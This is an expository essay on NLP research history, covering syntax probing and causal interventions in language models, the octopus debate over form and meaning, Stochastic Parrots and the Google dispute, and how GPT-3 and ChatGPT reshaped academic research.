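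The control has also had critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that a network's internal values can't help with a random task. Those values identify each word, which is most of what a probe needs to memorise the labels. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) hid words and measured how much BERT's output changed, instead of training a probe. The resulting trees were barely closer to linguists' trees than those built by trivial rules. The paper's explanation was that BERT may organise sentences in its own way, which need not match the linguists' analysis.

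### Which rule a network uses

Even a selective probe shows only that some information is present. BERT apparently encoded the difference between subjects and objects but did not use it on McCoy's sentences. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means changing something inside the network and watching the output. For the sentence about the keys, they could replace the internal values that seem to carry "plural" with those from "The key to the cabinet". If the preferred verb changes from "are" to "is", the network was using the original values.

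Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, combined such an experiment with an old problem in linguistics. "My walrus does move" becomes the question "Does my walrus move?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. Both rules give the same question for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". They give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

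Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on questions that fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule, then tested them on sentences where only the main-clause rule works. The networks had seen such sentences in training, but only in a copying task. Earlier studies had mostly found that networks learned the first-auxiliary rule. Ahuja and colleagues found that this depended on what the network had to predict. Networks trained to predict every word, in the statement as well as the question, chose the right auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some training runs reached 100%. Networks trained on other objectives, such as predicting only the question, did much worse. Across five tasks, including German questions and passives, only full language modelling, in which the network predicts every word, worked well every time. In 2016 language modelling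 had looked like the weakest way to teach grammar. These were artificial sentences with a small vocabulary, though, so the result is better evidence of what word prediction favours than of what chatbots have learned from the web.

The researchers' explanation is that training has to fit all the words at once, and a grammar with phrases describes them more simply than a rule that treats a sentence as a list of words. They checked this by scoring hand-built grammars of both types for simplicity and fit. The transformers generally followed the main-clause rule when the grammar with phrases scored higher, and did not follow it in a case where that grammar scored lower.

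They then took a half-trained network that chose the right auxiliary 30% of the time and switched off some of its attention heads, the parallel sets of attention calculations in each layer. Switching off one group of heads left a network that was right on 100% of the test sentences. Switching off a different group left one that scored 0% on them but was still perfect on the ambiguous sentences. The network therefore contained both rules, and in most of their experiments it still did at the end of training. They found neither rule when they applied the same procedure to networks with random parameters. When they added 10,000 examples that ruled out the first-auxiliary rule, no part of the network learned it. Whether a network like this knows the rule may have no yes-or-no answer.

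Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite this work and causal-intervention studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, and that some of these representations are shared across languages. They concede that the models' implicit trees can be wrong and don't always generalise as people would. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviewed the earlier evidence and reached a similar but more tentative view. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that interventions can mislead too, because deleting one direction from a network's internal values doesn't show whether the network needed the information, which may survive elsewhere. The paper still uses shuffled labels to check its probes. On a task with nested brackets, the real probes were right every time, while the control probes were right about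 24% of the time, no better than a baseline that ignores the network.

### Asking a model or measuring it

Chatbots could simply be asked whether a sentence was grammatical. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada put this question to three OpenAI models and 80 people. The models did worse than the people, tended to say yes whether or not the sentence was grammatical, and often changed their answers when asked again. In 2024 Hu, Mahowald and colleagues re-tested models on the same material by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to paired sentences, and reported that the models did nearly perfectly.

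Both results can be true of one model. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, one acceptable and one not. With invented probabilities, the two methods might give this:

| | "The keys to the cabinet **are** on the table" | "The keys to the cabinet **is** on the table" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "yes" when asked if it is grammatical | 0.90 | 0.75 | "Yes" to both, so one right out of two |
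| Probability of the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.12 | 0.04 | Prefers "are", which is right |

The critics replied that the second method is too generous. People can judge a sentence on its own, so if probability reflected grammar, there should be a cut-off with the good sentences on one side and the bad ones on the other. In 13 models, they found that even the best cut-off sorted only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. But every extra word makes a sentence less probable. "The keys is here" may well be more probable than a correct twenty-word sentence about enzymes, even for a model that never makes a mistake in agreement, so this result doesn't show much about whether the model has learned the rule. The critics have a stronger point when they say that a preference within pairs falls short of human judgement. Preferring "The keys are here" to "The keys is here" shows that a model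 can distinguish the two, but not that it can recognise a bad sentence without a comparison.

The first method has a different weakness, since it tests whether a model can talk about grammar. Lupyan (2025) reports in *Large language models have learned to use language* that models trained only to predict words can't make explicit judgements, even though the probabilities they assign separate good sentences from bad. The ability seems to appear after a little further training on instructions, even when that training includes no grammar questions. Similarly, Lupyan's five-year-old speaks well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Newer models have done much better when asked for judgements. Hu's team found that GPT-4 judged sentences more accurately than people did, though the critics suggested that it might have seen the test items online. Lupyan and Mahowald were both on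 Hu's team, so neither is a neutral judge of this dispute.

In 2025 Dentella, Günther and Leivada, with Elliot Murphy and others, stated in a paper's title that ChatGPT does not represent fundamental principles of linguistic structure. In one prompt they defined "glart" as both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. If the verb works like English "please", the first three words can mean "creatures that creatures please". That subject is plural, so the next word should be "glart", and the string breaks the same agreement rule as "The keys to the cabinet is".

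Futrell and Mahowald answered that they, as professional linguists, weren't sure what to say, because the prompt doesn't settle whether the verb takes an object or which creature does the pleasing. They tried it on the latest ChatGPT and Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy's team intended, and added that a different order of roles might change it. Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked the strangest of the team's prompts, and that single prompts are a poor way to test models. Still, later models did not repeat the failure, and the puzzle would defeat many fluent speakers. Murphy's team also asked models to draw a tree for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" according to Chomsky's current theory. Drawing it takes training in that theory, and interventions like those above are a better way to learn whether a model represents the structure.

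### Mechanistic interpretability and the older field

The people best known for such interventions often have no background in linguistics. Jaap Jumelet, who came to the subject through Linzen's paper, recalls in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) that interpretability was a small niche of NLP around 2018. A few years later it was one of the most fashionable topics in AI, under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and much of the attention went to a different group of people.

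*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups of researchers came to study language models in similar ways. Researchers in NLP had been analysing neural language models since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, drew large crowds from 2018, and the ACL's main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. That same year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for work on networks that recognise images. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's decision, and which other researchers were beginning to distrust. Olah tried to work out the network's computation, as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. This was new in image recognition. Members of his group later moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models,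 where others were already doing something similar.

The best-known early finding in mechanistic interpretability concerns repetition. Given the text "ABABA", a transformer predicts "B". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it, which the network then repeats. Earlier NLP studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time, so explaining how two of them work together was an advance. The explanation is still partial, and under the strictest definition of the field, researchers would also have to show how the network recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from there to its output.

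Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous research. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed. When it reached academic conferences, they complained that it ignored theirs. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper had failed to engage with five years of research. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited activation patching, the technique of swapping internal values between two inputs, to a 2022 paper, although NLP researchers had used it in 2020.

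Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from NLP, record fewer complaints by mechanistic researchers about NLP. Nanda described mechanistic interpretability as different mainly in culture and "research taste". Criticism of saliency maps prompted Olah's work, but the same criticism applies to much probing, which finds information without showing that the network uses it. NLP researchers had made this point about their own methods and had sometimes run causal tests, though mechanistic researchers tested their claims about attention this way more often. Mechanistic researchers may also have taken NLP researchers' silence on the forums for lack of interest. The ACL's restrictions on posting papers before review, which it has since lifted, discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there.

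NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers have since moved closer, partly because of money. Charities concerned with AI risk have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and students ask for it by name, so NLP researchers have adopted the label. By 2024 the label could mean a causal account of a network's computations, any study of its internals, or work by people from certain forums. Meetings on mechanistic interpretability now often include NLP researchers as speakers. The two groups also share some methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review written for AI safety, presents Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a standard check on probes. In 2024, though, NLP researchers were still more likely to draw on linguistics, and mechanistic researchers still preferred machine learning conferences to the ACL's.

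Futrell and Mahowald quote two skeptics from AI safety, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who wrote in 2025 that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald reply that anyone explaining how a network handles language will need the concepts of linguistics or will have to reinvent them. The walrus experiment partly supports this reply, since Ahuja and colleagues could search for two rules only because linguists had already described them. But Ahuja and colleagues also trained transformers with a single attention head per layer, which chose the right auxiliary about 70% of the time, more often than networks with four heads. The researchers could find neither rule in the single-head networks and don't know how those networks chose the auxiliary.

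## The argument over form and meaning, 2018 to 2022

A neural network can learn to put "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" without connecting the word "key" to anything that opens a door. By 2018 researchers were nevertheless writing that such networks "understand" or "comprehend" language, and a long argument about those words began on Twitter. In 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, presented one side of it at the ACL's annual conference. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argues that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. The paper won a prize at the conference, and much of the later debate about whether language models understand anything starts from it.

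### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Meaning, in their definition, links those forms to something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning what people use expressions to convey. *M* is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with a speaker's wish for some air in a particular room. Understanding means recovering the intent from the expression.

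Conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes every time anyone uses it, is rarely enough by itself for a listener to understand a speaker. Someone who says "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera" is talking about posing with one hand inside the coat, and the listener has to work that out from what they know about Napoleon and photographs. Bender and Koller hold that conventional meanings also connect language to the world, because people must be able to check whether a sentence is true.

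They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. The argument then has these steps:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents, which lie outside language | Definition |
| A language model learns only by predicting strings | Definition |
| Its training data therefore contain forms but no intents | Factual, and true or false of each system |
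| Forms alone don't carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation | Factual, about what a learner can infer |
| A language model therefore can't learn meaning | Conclusion |
| It would fail a sensitive enough test | Prediction about behaviour |

Bender and Koller's definitions of form and meaning can be criticized, but no experiment can refute them. Their claim about what a learner can infer from form could be false even if one accepts both definitions, and they support it mainly with thought experiments. They also cite research finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. In another study, babies learning English came to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children learn language through contact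 with people, but weaker evidence about a machine that reads more text than any child could hear. Since television also shows pictures, they don't suggest that adding pictures to text would be enough for a machine to learn meaning.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it predicts B's replies accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

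O handles small talk well, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to and can't try the design. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A described something with ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has no useful answer. Bender and Koller described the same emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

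In another version, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair, and say this is their point. Someone who knows what a Java program means can say what it does, but Bender and Koller argue that the code alone does not provide that knowledge.

Many researchers treated the octopus thought experiment as a test that a model might pass. In the conference's online chat, Bender answered that it was meant to show what is missing from O's input, not to settle when O could fool A. But the paper also predicts that a system trained on form would eventually fail, so the critics weren't simply misreading it.

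### How much a learner can get from form

Julian Michael, the doctoral student who remembered people dropping their projects after BERT, wrote the most careful account of that discussion, *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020). He points out that the prediction is only that the octopus would fail some test, so success on any particular test doesn't refute it. Bender and Koller had given simple arithmetic as an example of something that GPT-2 and, they thought, any pure language model couldn't do. By July 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen had reported that GPT-3, its successor, got their arithmetic questions right and gave reasonable advice about the bear after some coaxing. Michael thought the bear advice proved little, since GPT-3 had almost certainly been trained on similar advice from the US National Park Service. The arithmetic is more direct evidence against the prediction.

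He also thought that GPT-2's failures were weak evidence. GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, and people don't write mainly to state obvious truths. "Pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk". When a researcher gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___", its top two predictions were "robin" and "bird". That could mean that BERT had not learned what a robin is, or just that its training had never rewarded truthful completions.

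Michael's main objection extends the story. Suppose O has learned from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what the words refer to. O swims to the surface, and A shows him a light thing and a dark thing, then a warm colour and a cool one, and so on. O can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender had accepted something close to this in the chat, writing that with "a toe hold somewhere", the patterns in language could take a learner a long way. This leaves only the claim that some part of meaning has to come from outside the text. Nobody knew how large that part was, and Michael thought it might be quite small.

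The Java example has the same weakness. Programmers often write checks into their code, such as a line stating that f(3) equals 9. To predict the number after "f(3) equals", a model must, in effect, run f. Bender and Koller had already answered that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise such checks, and that this would be partial grounding, meaning a connection between the forms and something outside them. Michael replied that the developers needn't do anything special, because predicting these lines is part of predicting code.

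Mathematics can address whether the checks would be enough. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) imagine a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. Real code gives a learner less, because it contains only the checks that programmers happened to write. They count the learner as understanding the language if its representations of any two expressions are always enough to tell whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

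If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, the learner succeeds. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one with the same value as the expression it is working on. It stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "3+1", so both expressions get the same label, which represents their meaning.

This fails when an expression can have different values in different places, as variables in programs and pronouns in English do. Merrill and colleagues construct programs that print whether a number *n* is less than *M*, a secret value that is fixed throughout the language and may be infinite. If *M* is infinite, "*n* < *M*" always has the same value as "True". Suppose the learner checks the numbers up to 1,000 and finds the two expressions equal every time. *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the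 expressions differ from *n* = 1,001 onwards. The learner has the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same answer and be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises after any finite number of checks.

Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, but they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. The proof is correct, but it supports the case less than it seems to. It requires the learner to make no mistakes over infinitely many contexts. If nobody ever uses a number above a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find *M*, as Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote. Someone who could run these programs would also see "True" up to 1,000 and be no better off. The learner fails because it has only finitely many observations, and that limit applies with or without access to the world.

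### Does meaning have to lie outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition instead. Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill worked at DeepMind. They argue that a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts, a view that philosophers call conceptual role theory. For example, anyone who knows the term "postage stamp" would accept stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bought and tracked entirely online, without having seen one. They know that a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people did not have to relearn how to buy stamps.

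If this is right, text might teach a model much about meaning, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning this way to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a 2021 study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of how colours relate to one another, and another in which a few examples were enough to link a language model's words to real things. Those results resemble Michael's scenario in which the octopus comes ashore.

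Piantadosi and Hill's objection to Bender and Koller is partly misdirected, though. They say the octopus story assumes that words get their meaning by referring to objects, and they give counterexamples such as "justice" and "king of San Francisco". But Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers intend, and they expressly allow intents about abstract or imaginary worlds. Piantadosi and Hill have less evidence about intent. They think large networks probably plan what they write in some implicit way, which in 2022 was mostly a conjecture. They also concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like.

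The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bender and Koller grant that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection" of it. Piantadosi and Hill say that language models have some of the meaning and lack some. Whether to call this partial reflection "meaning" is largely a choice of words. Translation is a harder case for Bender and Koller. Programs had begun to learn translation using separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched sentences, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can give that second answer, it is hard to say what result would count against their conclusion.

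Another reply accepts that words refer to things but denies that each speaker needs their own contact with those things. People who never met the mathematician Peano can refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to people who did. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may refer in the same way, since the model learned them from that community's writing. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) goes further, defending the view that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. If so, a system can produce meaningful text without understanding any of it, and this reply supports the claim that a model's words have meaning more than the claim that the model understands them.

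Some philosophers and linguists, including Christopher Potts, took neither side. Their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large models used as the basis for other systems, concluded that there was no definitive reason to think such models could never understand language, and no obvious reason to think they could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book, reports that NLP researchers split about evenly on the question in a 2022 survey, and that Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should settle it by studying the models' internal representations.

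### What Bender has argued since

Bender has kept to her 2020 conclusion. In slides for a later talk to doctors, she asks the audience how they might learn Thai from Thai books alone. They could look for a translation of a book they already know, but that brings in outside information, and she says that only strategies of this kind work. The octopus thought experiment reached a general audience in March 2023 through a magazine profile, Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023). On March 25, 2025, Bender debated whether LLMs really understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, at an event listed as *The Great Chatbot Debate* (Computer History Museum, 2025). The "Sparks" in the title of the museum's report, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (Computer History Museum, 2025), refers to a 2023 paper, with Bubeck as lead author, that found "sparks" of general intelligence in an LLM.

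In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna mostly argue that AI products used in areas such as healthcare, education and policing are unreliable and unjust. They still make the argument about form, which a review in The India Forum (2025) illustrates with the word "cat". A model learns that "cat" often appears near "furry", but because it learns this only from text, it never connects the word to the animal.

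### Training on more than form

By 2025 developers no longer trained chatbots only to predict strings. They also used photographs with descriptions, people's judgements of which reply was better, and the results of running code. Bender and Koller define language models as systems trained purely to predict strings, so these chatbots fall outside their definition. They had already written that if developers added other kinds of data, a system could conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data", and they mentioned photographs and records of whether a conversation succeeded.

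The additions differ in how far they go. Running code supplies the pairs of inputs and outputs that the Java example left out and that Bender and Koller call the meaning of a program. For programming languages, then, the premise that the model receives only form is false. Captioned photographs give a model something to connect "coconut" to. In Bender and Koller's example for English, a model trained on text and photographs separately must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now train models on the two together, and chatbots routinely answer such questions.

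Human feedback is weaker evidence of intent. A rater's preference for one reply suggests that it suited what the person wanted, but the rater is often guessing what a stranger meant. Still, the octopus never got even this much information about intent. Bender could answer that none of this resembles a child and a parent looking at the same dog, each knowing that the other is looking, and studies of children suggest that this matters for people. But that is a new argument, about how much contact with the world and with people is enough. The 2020 argument doesn't apply to current chatbots, which leaves open whether they understand.

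### *Stochastic Parrots*

Many people know the debate only by a phrase from a different paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ask whether language models can be too big. They ran no new experiments, but brought together earlier research on the harm that large models might do. Their main claims depend on Bender and Koller's argument to very different degrees:

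| Claim | Some of the evidence | Does it require that models don't understand? |
|---|---|---|
| Training is costly, and the costs fall on people who gain least | One training procedure, which included an automatic search for a good design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of CO₂, against about 5 tonnes per person per year | No |
| Huge collections of web text leave people out | GPT-2's text came from pages linked on Reddit, and 67% of US Reddit users were men | No |
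| Models reproduce the biases of their text | BERT associated mentions of disability with more negative words | No |
| Beating benchmarks misdirects research | About 26% of papers sampled from leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT, whose scores on some tests collapsed when researchers removed accidental clues | Mostly |
| Fluent text misleads readers | A mistranslated Facebook post led to an arrest | Partly |

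The claims about data are the most detailed. To clean one collection, its makers threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, but probably also many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, since otherwise nobody can find out afterwards what a model learned from. These claims don't depend on a theory of meaning, because a system that understood every word of an unrepresentative collection could still be biased.

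The claim about fluency depends only in part on whether the system understands language. Facebook's translation program turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent, so it gave the reader no sign of a mistake. A program that understood Arabic fairly well could have made the same error. Bender and colleagues also worried that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts to make recruits feel that many others agreed with them. That risk grows as the text becomes more convincing, whether or not the system understands it.

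"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also explains why generated text misleads readers. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning, and calls such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It argues that generated text has no basis in any intent, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind, and couldn't have, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This repeats Bender and Koller's 2020 argument with a stronger conclusion. Experiments can test whether a network contains something like a model of the world, and Piantadosi and Hill could already cite a 2021 study that found networks keeping track of objects and situations as a text went on.

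In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest a different test of whether a system has communicative intent, which is whether the system, or the organisation using it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A law or a contract could meet this condition, but no amount of training data could. A hospital that accepts liability for its chatbot's advice would meet at least half of it without changing the model. The test may be the more useful part of the paper for a health minister, but it is an odd account of intent, since someone who lies anonymously online intends to deceive without being accountable to anyone.

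### Goldberg's criticism and the dispute at Google

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and recommended reading it. He had attacked the overclaiming in 2017 and would soon publish with Merrill on the limits of learning meaning, so he can't fairly be called an enthusiast for the other side. He objected that the dangers had nothing to do with size. A small model can also learn from bad text and be just as opaque, so the focus on size might lead readers to conclude wrongly that small models are safe. Some larger models even needed less computing than smaller ones.

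Goldberg was right that the title asks a poor question, but he overstated the point when he wrote that no concern in the paper was about size. Bender and colleagues report that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training text, and a collection of text can become too large for anyone to document. A reader who replied to Goldberg added that large models are harder to inspect because running them takes several expensive processors.

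Goldberg also objected on political grounds that the paper assumed a model should reflect the world as its writers wanted it to be, when he thought reflecting how people use language was also a reasonable aim. For example, a filter can't detect slurs if its training data contained none, and a historian studying old newspapers needs a model that reflects their prejudices. Several readers replied that the paper only lists harms that might follow from deploying such a model and doesn't say how every model should behave. Goldberg then added a note saying that if this reading was right, little disagreement remained.

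By then the paper was famous for the dispute it had caused at Google. Bender gives her side in a set of slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). The paper began as an exchange of messages between her and Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google. It had seven authors, five of them at Google, and passed the company's internal review before they submitted it. In late November 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked what the company objected to, and on December 2, in Bender's words, Google fired her. Google said that Gebru had resigned. On February 19, 2021 it also fired Margaret Mitchell, another of the authors. The published paper names four authors, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's collection of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, records that MIT Technology Review had explained the paper's contents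 on December 4, 2020, about three months before the conference.

### What the field was arguing about

The disagreement over the definition of "meaning" made many people angry, partly because Bender and Koller drew a conclusion about how the field should spend its time. They noted that researchers who wrote grammars and those who counted words had both felt they were making steady progress, until the limits of each method became obvious. Rising scores therefore can't show that a field is climbing "the right hill". They wanted researchers to value the slow work of designing better tests and to analyse a model's successes as suspiciously as its failures.

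*Stochastic Parrots* asked more bluntly whether a model that could "cheat its way through" tests of understanding had taught anyone anything, and it called for more work on methods that need less data and could serve more languages. This was a criticism of researchers who had been publishing papers that used BERT to raise benchmark scores, and it could affect their funding. Researchers at universities that couldn't afford to train large models had more reason to welcome it. John Pierce had made much the same complaint in 1969, but about a small field with little money at stake.

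The dispute at Google then raised the separate question of whether a company should be able to stop its researchers from publishing criticism of its products. Researchers who thought that Google had behaved badly, but that language models did learn some meaning, found that these views now sounded contradictory, although they are compatible. Michael had tried in 2020 to separate the philosophical claim from the practical advice. He found the claim about what a learner could do rather narrow, but thought researchers could easily overvalue scaling compared with slower work on what they are trying to achieve. He also gave a practical reason for caution that doesn't depend on the octopus argument, which is that a model trained on text has no special category for facts. It has learned a mixture of encyclopedia entries, news reports and common beliefs, which usually but not always agree, and whoever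 builds a product from the model has to decide which of these should count as true.

Developers mostly continued building large models. In her slides of September 2022, Bender asks whether this development has slowed since the paper, and answers "No". She lists a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA and a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, each about three times the size of GPT-3. On whether documentation of data and models had become more common, she answers "Yes, but…".

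## How the field changed after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their octopus thought experiment to the ACL, OpenAI released GPT-3. It was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and users could get it to do a new task by describing it in a few lines of English. In a 2025 oral history by Quanta Magazine, 19 people, ranging from doctoral students to professors and company founders, described what that had been like and what happened when ChatGPT followed. They spoke with hindsight, and the magazine edited their answers and doesn't explain how it chose the interviewees. Their accounts are good evidence of what happened to particular people but weaker evidence of how common those experiences were.

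### Expecting GPT-3 to fail

Christopher Potts, who had taken neither side on whether such models could understand language, tried GPT-3 early because someone in his group at Stanford had access. He planned to show his colleagues that it had only memorised the things that impressed them, by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail. After several informal tests, he admitted to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

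Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the tasks that his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". He was comparing only results on tasks, and a dissertation should also explain why its method works. GPT-3 did not help with that, but the students had mostly been trying to get the tasks done.

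GPT-3 was also unreliable. Yejin Choi judged that about two thirds of the common-sense knowledge it produced was good, compared with almost none from GPT-2. Nazneen Rajani found that it would answer "no" when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's code private and charged for access. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalls that for a while people frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3. Some called such work "API science", after the interface through which customers send requests to a company's model. They objected that nobody could reproduce an experiment on a product. Others answered that the most capable systems were the ones worth studying, whoever owned them. Anna Rogers, who was considering another benchmark, stopped seeing the point of what she called "product testing for free", because she would learn something about GPT-3 but would not answer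 a research question.

### Research that ended overnight

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. A week later, at one of the field's main conferences, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last NLP conference. Tom McCoy points out that researchers often lose a single project to a competitor, but ChatGPT made whole types of research uninteresting or impractical for universities.

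Potts gives the example of sentiment classification, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. He used to work on it a great deal, but it is now peripheral. Labelling the AT&T operators' "Mickey Mouse" comments was a problem of this kind. Researchers could once have spent years on better features for classifying the comments. A user can now ask a chatbot in one sentence to sort them.

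Doctoral students had the most to lose. Liam Dugan, then in his second year at Pennsylvania, remembers that students who had started their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Some formed support groups. He knew nobody who quit, but he saw people slow their work or become cynical. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares models, Rajani's manager told her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that the rest would have to either build models from scratch or train them to follow instructions.

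Rogers was not worried, because she doesn't think anyone has solved language. An example from Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India supports her view. After ChatGPT came out, many people in India wanted to have models work in English and then translate the output. An arithmetic problem about dividing a key lime pie can be translated into correct Hindi, but most Indians don't know what a key lime pie is.

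### Closed models, money and the press

After 2022, research on the strongest models depended on what their owners allowed. If a company keeps its training text secret, outsiders can't check whether it contained their test questions. At the ACL's 2025 meeting, Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh called for a return to experiments in which researchers know what a model has been trained on (Friedrich 2025, *Conference Report ACL 2025*). Friedrich suggests testing a model on material written after its training data ended as a partial remedy, but this has to be repeated for each new model. At the same meeting, Ed Hovy said that papers that merely report what an LLM can do are like popcorn, which satisfies for ten minutes. The next model usually overturns such papers' results.

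Beltagy compares large models to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that physicists need for certain experiments. A researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed made the same comparison, but the collider is a public project and most LLMs belong to companies. Partly for this reason, the Allen Institute built an open model, OLMo, which few universities could afford to do. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees feared "an upper class of AI", though people inside large companies also complained of too little computing power.

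At the same time, getting started in research became faster. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that new students, who once needed about six months to get going, now needed a few weeks because they could reuse shared software and models. Much of the field's new work consisted of testing chatbots, because anyone who can write English can test one and training a competing one is very expensive.

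Many researchers also worked for companies. Bowman moved to Anthropic. Julian Michael, who wrote the long reply to the octopus paper, went to Scale AI to work on safety and alignment, and Rajani founded a start-up. The oral history shows individual moves like these, but not how many researchers left universities. Others held posts at both a university and a company. At the ACL's 2026 meeting, two of the three speakers on a panel called "Academic vs Industry perspective" were listed with both (ACL 2026).

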